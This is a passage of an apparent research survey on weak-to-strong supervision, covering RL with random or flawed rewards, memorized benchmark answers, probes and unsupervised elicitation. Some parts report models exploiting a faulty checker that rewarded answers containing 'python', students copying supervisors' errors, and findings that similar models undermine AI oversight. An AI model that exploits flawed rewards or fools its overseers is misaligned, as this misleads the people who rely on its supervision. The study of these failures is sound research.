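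Part of what the models learned from fine-tuning was the format of the task. After fine-tuning, the early checkpoints did well only when the test prompts had the same format as the training examples, while later ones could also follow a written instruction. A model can learn format from weak labels too, since even a wrong label shows what an answer should look like.

Developers have since used brief fine-tuning to follow a model's progress. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model with seven billion parameters, describes this before and after mid-training, a phase in which the model still learns to predict tokens, but from text with more mathematics, code, reasoning and instructions. The developers fine-tuned each saved model on the same data and then tested it.

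| Benchmark | Before mid-training | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35.83% | 74.12% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 43.29% | 73.78% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 29.57% | 72.64% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.17% | 72.63% |

The fine-tuning differed slightly, with three passes through the data for the final model and two for the earlier ones, and the developers treat the figures as a diagnostic, not a matched comparison. Still, one extra pass probably explains little of a 38-point gain. Mid-training used about 600 billion tokens, roughly a fifth of them mathematics, so the model had ample opportunity to learn what the brief fine-tuning then brought out.

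The MMLU figures also suggest that fine-tuning can make an ability harder to detect, so a low ceiling may be due to the fine-tuning rather than the checkpoint. Before mid-training, the fine-tuned model scored 44%, but the last five checkpoints of general pretraining averaged almost 60% on a subset of MMLU without any fine-tuning. The two tests may have used different prompts, so the gap is only approximate.

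### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning, the model needs no worked solutions. It writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

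Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first answer has an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more likely. The other three each have an advantage of −0.58 and become less likely. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

An early checkpoint must therefore succeed occasionally by itself. If it answers each problem correctly 2% of the time, a group of 32 answers contains at least one correct answer 48% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, this falls to 3%.

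Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early such training can work. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints, and trained them with GRPO, sampling 32 answers per problem. This raised the 4-billion-token checkpoint's accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did as well as fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning.

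For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds failed to improve, and Bansal and colleagues report the favourable ones. The 18% therefore shows what is possible from that checkpoint but not what is typical. In one failed run from 4 billion tokens, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run, but on held-out problems the failed run earned only the small reward for correct formatting.

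The pretraining data also made an early start easier, because about 20% of it was high-quality mathematics. The first 4 billion tokens therefore included about 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics. The gains were weaker on the harder problems in the MATH dataset. Pretraining on another 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics made these gains much larger, but quadrupling the model's size did not. When the gains appear depends on how much relevant text the model has seen, as with the facts that Merullo and colleagues studied.

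To distinguish new abilities from old ones, Bansal and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If the model is right with probability p on a problem, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If training only made the model more consistent, pass@1 would rise and pass@32 would hardly change. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint, both rose, and they conclude that the training expanded what the model could do. But pass@32 can also rise when the model gets more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If its chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 0.5% to 5%, pass@32 rises from 15% to 81%.

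Training made ten passes over about 80,000 problems with 32 answers per problem, or roughly 26 million checked answers, so the model could have learned a lot from the rewards themselves. The student models in Yao and colleagues' work learned from only 4,000 weak labels. So although correct rewards can work from the 4-billion-token checkpoint onward in this model, a small set of weak labels could well fail at that checkpoint.

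Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found less support for an early start in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models of 5 million to one billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on sequences of possible moves, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They rewarded a model only if it played every move of the solution correctly.

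Reinforcement learning from weakly pretrained checkpoints gave limited gains. With the same amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher (absolute rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99). Models pretrained on more games also improved faster as reinforcement learning continued. A one-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern on mathematics when tested at checkpoints from 10 to 200 billion tokens.

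The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. Bansal and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning improves an early checkpoint, while Shen and colleagues also ask whether more pretraining would have been a better use of the same compute. A rise from 2% to 18% shows that reinforcement learning helped, but further pretraining might have helped more. In a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning was 5% with a small compute budget and 32% with a larger one.

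In chess, training on easy puzzles mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. A move with a probability of 4% turns up at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time, so the model could already play it, though the rewards were still needed to mark it as correct. In such cases the difference between eliciting and teaching is one of degree, and a weak supervisor that approved wrong moves the model already favoured could easily strengthen those instead.

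### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points on MATH-500. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't teach a model to recognise correct answers.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to behaviour learned in pretraining, which GRPO strengthens through clipping. Clipping limits how much the training encourages a change in a token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the old probability, the training stops pushing a token at 0.10 upwards once it reaches 0.12. For a token at 0.85 the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restricts its increase. Likely behaviour may therefore become more likely even with random rewards.

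Qwen often reasons by writing code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using code rose from about 65% to over 90% under such uninformative rewards, and that accuracy rose with it. If this explanation is right, the training elicited a method that Qwen had learned in pretraining but did not always use.

Another explanation is that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in rewards, reports that Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama.

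Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the model for signs of memorized answers. As they trained Qwen on incorrect rewards, it gave the MATH-500 answers a higher probability while becoming worse at predicting the full text. They traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or suppress it by rescaling particular neurons. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark they consider free of leaks, the gain was small. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which Yan and colleagues tentatively attributed to better formatting or latent ability.

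*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes improvement under random rewards to the model's strength and rejects clipping as the cause. A strong model writes few wrong answers, so few of them are rewarded by chance. If coin flips decide the rewards, a model that gets six of eight answers right has one wrong answer rewarded on average, compared with three for a model that gets only two right. Random rewards should therefore do less damage to a strong model, making improvement more likely.

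Some of the 21.4 points may come from a starting score that was too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template sharply reduces the accuracy of Qwen's base models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a good prompt with a few examples, which requires no training. Gains that a better prompt could match are very shallow elicitation.

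Weak supervision lies between correct and random rewards. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, Gupta and Joshi describe the remaining signal as

J = 1 − a − b

A checker that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones leaves half the signal, while a coin flip leaves none. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. The model did not learn when they reversed the rewards for half the questions, which removes the signal, so even Qwen models don't always gain from uninformative rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions.

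These errors were random, whereas a weak supervisor's errors often follow a pattern that the student can learn. In another experiment in the survey, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word *python*. The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct rewards.

### Identical answers and rewards for two checkpoints

If the outcome depends on what a model learned in pretraining, two checkpoints should respond differently to the same random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on OLMo-2-7B in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, at 3,896 billion tokens, with one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They had each checkpoint generate a set of answers to arithmetic word problems and gave every answer a random reward. They then trained both checkpoints on each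 set, in 16 runs of 500 updates each, and tested them on 200 new problems.

| Who wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

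Within each pair of rows, the two checkpoints trained on the same answers with the same rewards, including the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance. That number therefore can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more.

The first pair is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the later checkpoint's average gain comes from one run. That run gained 66.5 points to reach 80.0%, which alone adds 4.2 points to the average over 16 runs. Without it, the average gain would be about 0.4 points. In the second pair, dropping the best run still leaves an average of nearly 12 points for the later checkpoint and a little over 2 for the earlier one.

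The later checkpoint also started out more accurate, and it had just been trained on OLMo-2's mid-training mix, which includes the GSM8K training problems and similar material. The test problems were new, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, but the model may have learned the procedures for solving them during those 5 billion tokens. If so, random rewards would be eliciting something the model had only recently learned.

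Mao and colleagues also trained checkpoints in the usual way, on the checkpoints' own answers, with either correct or random rewards. At 34 billion tokens, neither kind helped, and the average gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random ones 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect of random rewards was unstable across twelve mid-training checkpoints, where the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

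The result at 34 billion tokens contrasts with the gain Bansal and colleagues obtained from 4 billion tokens in a smaller model. Their pretraining data were rich in mathematics, while OLMo-2's main pretraining data are mostly web text. Bansal and colleagues also trained until the results stopped improving, whereas Mao and colleagues stopped after 500 steps.

A checkpoint's initial accuracy was a poor predictor of how much it would improve with correct rewards. Two OLMo checkpoints each scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, but with correct rewards their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. The point in pretraining at which correct rewards became effective also differed between tasks. At 462 billion tokens, they brought OLMo-2 to 97.5% on questions about invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic. Weak rewards at that checkpoint would have been unlikely to work on arithmetic, but might have worked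 on the invented facts.

The best evidence that the training elicits an existing skill comes from prompts with no problem to solve. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Training on these prompts with random rewards raised the accuracy of a checkpoint 50 billion tokens into mid-training from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither the prompts nor the rewards could have taught the model arithmetic, so in the successful runs it must already have had the skill in some form.

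The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and identifying the best run requires correct answers. Mao and colleagues show that choosing among N runs adds at most log₂ N bits of information about the answers, which is 5 bits for 32 runs. Even this little information can be enough to pick a good model over a poor one, so average gains are a fairer measure of what random rewards achieve. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may only have learned a better way of producing its answers, without any deeper change in how it uses its knowledge.

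The same could happen when a student learns from weak labels by writing out its answers. It might beat its supervisor because training improved its format or habits, regardless of what the labels were. As a control, researchers could train a second copy of each checkpoint on the same prompts with random labels. Only the first student's lead over that copy would be evidence that the content of the weak labels helped.

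## Which of the readable concepts weak labels pick out

A student can learn from the content of its weak labels and still learn the wrong concept. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 claims as true or false. Among 600 of them, the true claims sound true and the false ones sound false, and the supervisor labels all 600 correctly. The other 400 are surprising truths and common misconceptions, and the supervisor labels half of them correctly.

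| | Claims | Labels that match the truth | Labels that match what sounds true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and plausibility agree | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Truth and plausibility conflict | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

Both rules fit 80% of the labels. A student that judges by truth would be right about every claim, while one that judges by plausibility would be right about only 600. With a ceiling of 100%, the performance gap recovered is 1 for the first student and −1 for the second. Yet both students could start from the same checkpoint, where a probe trained on correct labels might detect truth perfectly.

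Correct labels for claims on which the truth and plausibility rules disagree can distinguish the two rules. If the student treats every label as 80% reliable, the correct label for a surprising truth is four times as likely under the truth rule as under the plausibility rule (0.8 against 0.2), and five such labels favour the truth rule by 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. Correct labels for the other 600 claims add nothing, so someone who checked claims at random would have to check about a dozen to get five useful ones. Logical checks don't distinguish the rules, because a claim and its negation rarely both sound true, just as they can't both be true.

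In this example, salience acts like the student's starting odds. A student that starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of plausibility needs five useful labels to change its choice, and one that starts at a million to one needs ten. Counting the examples needed to change a model's choice is a practical way to measure salience, although fine-tuning isn't a calculation of this kind.

The model's uncertainty may also help identify useful examples. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) requested labels for the examples about which a model was least certain. Pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels, because the examples selected this way disambiguated the task, such as objects on unusual backgrounds. Models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. This may be because the distinguishing attributes were far more linearly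 separable in the pretrained models.

### Ease of extraction and evidence

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that two factors predict whether a fine-tuned model will use a feature: how easily a probe can extract it after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. A model can therefore use one concept over another that is also readable because the first is easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar preference when models learn from rewards.

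A model may keep this preference even when another concept agrees better with the labels. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes experiments by Hermann and Lampinen on image models. When two features predicted the label equally well, the models usually relied more on the one that had been more linearly decodable before training. They sometimes relied more on a less predictive feature that was linearly related to the label than on a more predictive one that was non-linearly related to it. So a model is more likely to use a concept that is linearly available, but this also depends on which other features are available.

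### Copying the supervisor's errors

A rule that predicts the supervisor's answer always fits the weak labels perfectly. Burns and colleagues measured how often students gave the same answer as their supervisors on test examples. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. After plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than that, so the students must have copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels.

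The loss term that raised recovery to nearly 80% on the language tasks works against this copying. It replaces each weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own answer, rose to 0.75 during training. If the supervisor gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student leans towards true, the student's answer counts as 1 and the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student can therefore keep its own answer when the supervisor disagrees, but this helps only if the student already leans towards the right concept. A student that judged the 1,000 claims by plausibility would become more confident in its misconceptions.

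How closely a student copies its supervisor also depends on the pattern of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a model's hidden states for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the numbers in each hidden state and the student used all of them, so the student could imitate the supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on it. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to give the same error rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels of an imitable supervisor, the student was about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

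They then added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's answer as an opinion, which made imitation trivial for a fine-tuned language model. The average performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the extra loss term. One added sentence is unlikely to have removed the model's knowledge of the answers. It is more likely that the model learned to repeat the stated opinion, which was easier to use than that knowledge and fitted the labels perfectly. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting human judgements. If they are, human supervisors could face the same problem without any such sentence in the prompt.

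A student may also gain from what its supervisor knows. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, the similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5.

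Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more from weak labels on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. Goel and colleagues attribute this to complementary knowledge, meaning that the supervisor has learned some things the student has not. If so, part of the gain comes from the labels teaching the student something new. The correlation also fits the imitation experiments, since the errors of a dissimilar supervisor may be harder for a student to copy.

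### Eliciting a concept or reshaping it

In 2023, Burns and colleagues also tested how salient the correct concepts already were in their GPT-4-family models. On seven language tasks, they compared fine-tuning on correct labels with prompts containing either zero or five correctly labelled examples. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models, prompting with five examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. Five examples can teach a model very little, so the largest models probably already had the relevant knowledge in a form that was easy to elicit.

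Accuracy fell when the five examples in the prompt had weak labels. For the largest students, prompting still matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, but fine-tuning with the extra loss term generally did better. Burns and colleagues suspect that similar tasks in the pretraining text help prompting more than fine-tuning.

In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on weak labels changes how readable the correct concept is. All the probes used the final hidden states, and the accuracies are averages over a subset of the language tasks. They gave numbers for three of the five accuracies and only plotted the other two.

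| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original model, weak labels | below 72% |
| Linear probe on the original model, correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels | noticeably below 78% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe on correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels raised the accuracy of the correct-label probe by six points, which closes 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. The weak labels therefore led the model to rearrange its hidden states so that the correct concept became more linearly readable, rather than just selecting a direction that was already there. When the whole model is trained, a concept doesn't strictly have to be linearly readable in the final layer before fine-tuning for weak labels to elicit it.

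This could still be elicitation. The model may have already held the information in a non-linear form or in an earlier layer, and fine-tuning may have made it readable to the probe. But weak labels also carry information about the task, so the model could have learned part of the concept from them.

The table also includes a case where weak labels failed to pick out a readable concept. After fine-tuning on weak labels, a final probe fitted with correct labels reached 78% accuracy from the model's hidden states, but the model's own answers were noticeably less accurate.

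Burns and colleagues also made a concept easier to elicit without labelling it. Before reward modelling, they trained the models to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which replies people had preferred. This raised the performance gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, and also using correct labels to choose when to stop training brought it to 30–40%. They interpret the gain as a sign that the concept had become more salient. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the models may have learned something from the text about what a good reply looks like.

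### Labels without a supervisor

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the supervisor altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. It gives each set the score

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, P is the pretrained model's probability for that label when the others appear in its prompt, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose the model gives every label in a set of 100 a probability of 0.9. The sum is then 100 × ln 0.9 = −10.5. If the labels follow no pattern and each has a probability of 0.5, the sum is −69.3.

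Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct. The search typically starts with eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes keeps it if the score falls, but less often as the search continues.

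The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels. In the table, each correct label for an assistant reply is one person's judgement.

| Task | Labels from the search | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
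| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The number of errors in the labels doesn't fully explain these results. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues prompted the models with labels that were as accurate as those from the search but had random errors, the models did substantially worse. The search's errors probably fall where the model's version of the concept differs from the benchmark's, so unlike random errors, they still fit one coherent concept.

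A test of when the method fails used an invented preference for poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which exactly one contained the word *sun*, and that poem counted as better. Llama 70B was told only to judge which poem was better. The search did no better than random guessing.

The word *sun* is surely readable from the hidden states, since even a classifier that sees only which words occur could label every pair correctly. The search failed to select it because its only evidence was the model's idea of a good poem, which has no particular connection to the sun. Wen, Ankner and colleagues designed the task to be impossible for this reason, so it doesn't show that weak labels would fail too. Labels from a supervisor that preferred the sun poem 75% of the time, with random errors, would provide the missing evidence, and a student could probably find the rule.

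In a follow-up, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that the close match with correct labels did not last when they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Correct labels then improved accuracy more, probably because so many correct labels teach the model something new. The researchers also warn that such methods may fail where people consistently hold a salient belief that is wrong, as with the misconceptions among the 1,000 claims.

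### Adding a competing feature

In most benchmarks, no other feature is more salient than the one researchers want. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added features to compete with it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to arithmetic word problems, one correct and one incorrect, and asked which was more correct. They then chose one solution in each pair at random and changed the prompt in one of three ways.

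| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the chosen solution | falls by more than 10 points |
| The chosen solution has extra punctuation | stays within 5 points |
| The chosen solution is in the past or future tense | stays within 2 points |

The methods included prompting with labels the model had generated itself and several kinds of linear probe. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that gives confident and opposite answers when the same claim is followed by *true* and by *false*. Another method takes the first principal component of the differences between those two versions. Like the theory of Yao and colleagues, it assumes that the wanted concept dominates the variation. A third method trains the probe on correct labels for an easier task, comparing two numbers, in the hope that the probe will also work on the target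 task.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion does more damage than punctuation or tense because it is more salient to the model. This is plausible, but they infer each feature's salience from the damage it does, so their experiment can't test the explanation. Unlike the other two features, a professor's opinion is also usually good evidence of whether arithmetic is correct, and the model had no information showing that this professor chose at random. The model may have been judging correctness from misleading evidence instead of following a different concept.

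Other tests avoid this ambiguity. One used political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, with the two labels uncorrelated. Every method matched leaning better than correctness when the prompt asked about leaning, and all except ensembles of principal components still did when it asked about correctness. On comments from news sites, most methods matched toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

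Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first trains a probe on the unlabelled hard task and the labelled easy task together, so that the easy labels can rule out irrelevant concepts. The second combines 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least some have learned the right concept, and weights them by their agreement with one another or by their performance on the easy task. Both remedies helped sometimes, but not reliably. They recommend testing new methods on datasets with competing features, because without correct labels nobody would notice in actual use that a probe had learned the wrong concept.

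They did not test fine-tuning on weak labels. These labels could add evidence for the correct concept, but they would favour the rival concept if the supervisor also defers to professors.

### Whether preferences change with pretraining

No published study appears to have tracked a concept's readability and salience across the checkpoints of one language model while also training students on weak labels. The closest evidence comes from three studies that each measured part of this.

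In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested twelve RoBERTa models they had pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words, along with the public RoBERTa model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on sentences whose labels fitted two rules equally well. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in *-ing* and also had *the* before *a*. They then tested each model on sentences where the grammatical rule, about the verb, and the surface rule, about word order, gave different labels, to see which rule it had learned. To measure how strongly a model preferred one rule, they replaced up to 1% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule.

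| Words in pretraining | Share of such examples at which the grammatical rule starts to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | preference already mixed at 0% |

Most of the models, including many trained on little text, could learn either kind of rule when the labels were unambiguous. Only detecting adjectives and one grammatical construction required about 100 million words of pretraining. Models therefore acquired usable grammatical features long before they relied on them when the labels were ambiguous. On one task, the public model needed 10 disambiguating examples among 10,000, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

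The comparison is between separate models that also differed in size, and the public one was trained on other kinds of text. Warstadt and colleagues also tested for the features by fine-tuning rather than with linear probes on frozen models, and their labels were ambiguous but not noisy. Still, this is the clearest sign that salience can lag far behind availability.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, did follow salience through a single kind of training, but with artificial facts. In their one-layer transformer, the salience of a fact with subject s and answer a is

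S = φ(a)ᵀ W φ(s)

where φ gives a token's embedding and W is the matrix that turns an attended token into output scores. S is therefore the score of the correct answer when the model looks only at the subject. The model answers wrongly when its attention to the subject falls to d/S or below, where d is a constant. If d is 0.5, a fact with a salience of 5 survives until attention drops to 0.1, while a fact with a salience of 1 fails at 0.5.

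Ghosal and colleagues prove that salience grows as the model sees a fact more often, and that fine-tuning on facts with low salience shifts attention away from the subject. The model then gives a generic answer, such as *actor* for anyone's occupation. In simulations, fine-tuning on the most common facts gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the rarest, even though the model could already recall all of them in the format used for pretraining. The difference shrank with further pretraining, so here too salience kept growing after the knowledge was available. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, where fine-tuning on the better-known half of the facts did 4% to 7% better on three benchmarks, but they tested only the finished models.

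The growth may not be steady in a large language model, since the OLMo 3 checkpoints that Wen, Wu and colleagues tested kept switching between what was true and what sounded true. One could measure both readability and salience on the same run by fitting a truth probe at each of those checkpoints and counting how many surprising truths a student must see before it follows truth.
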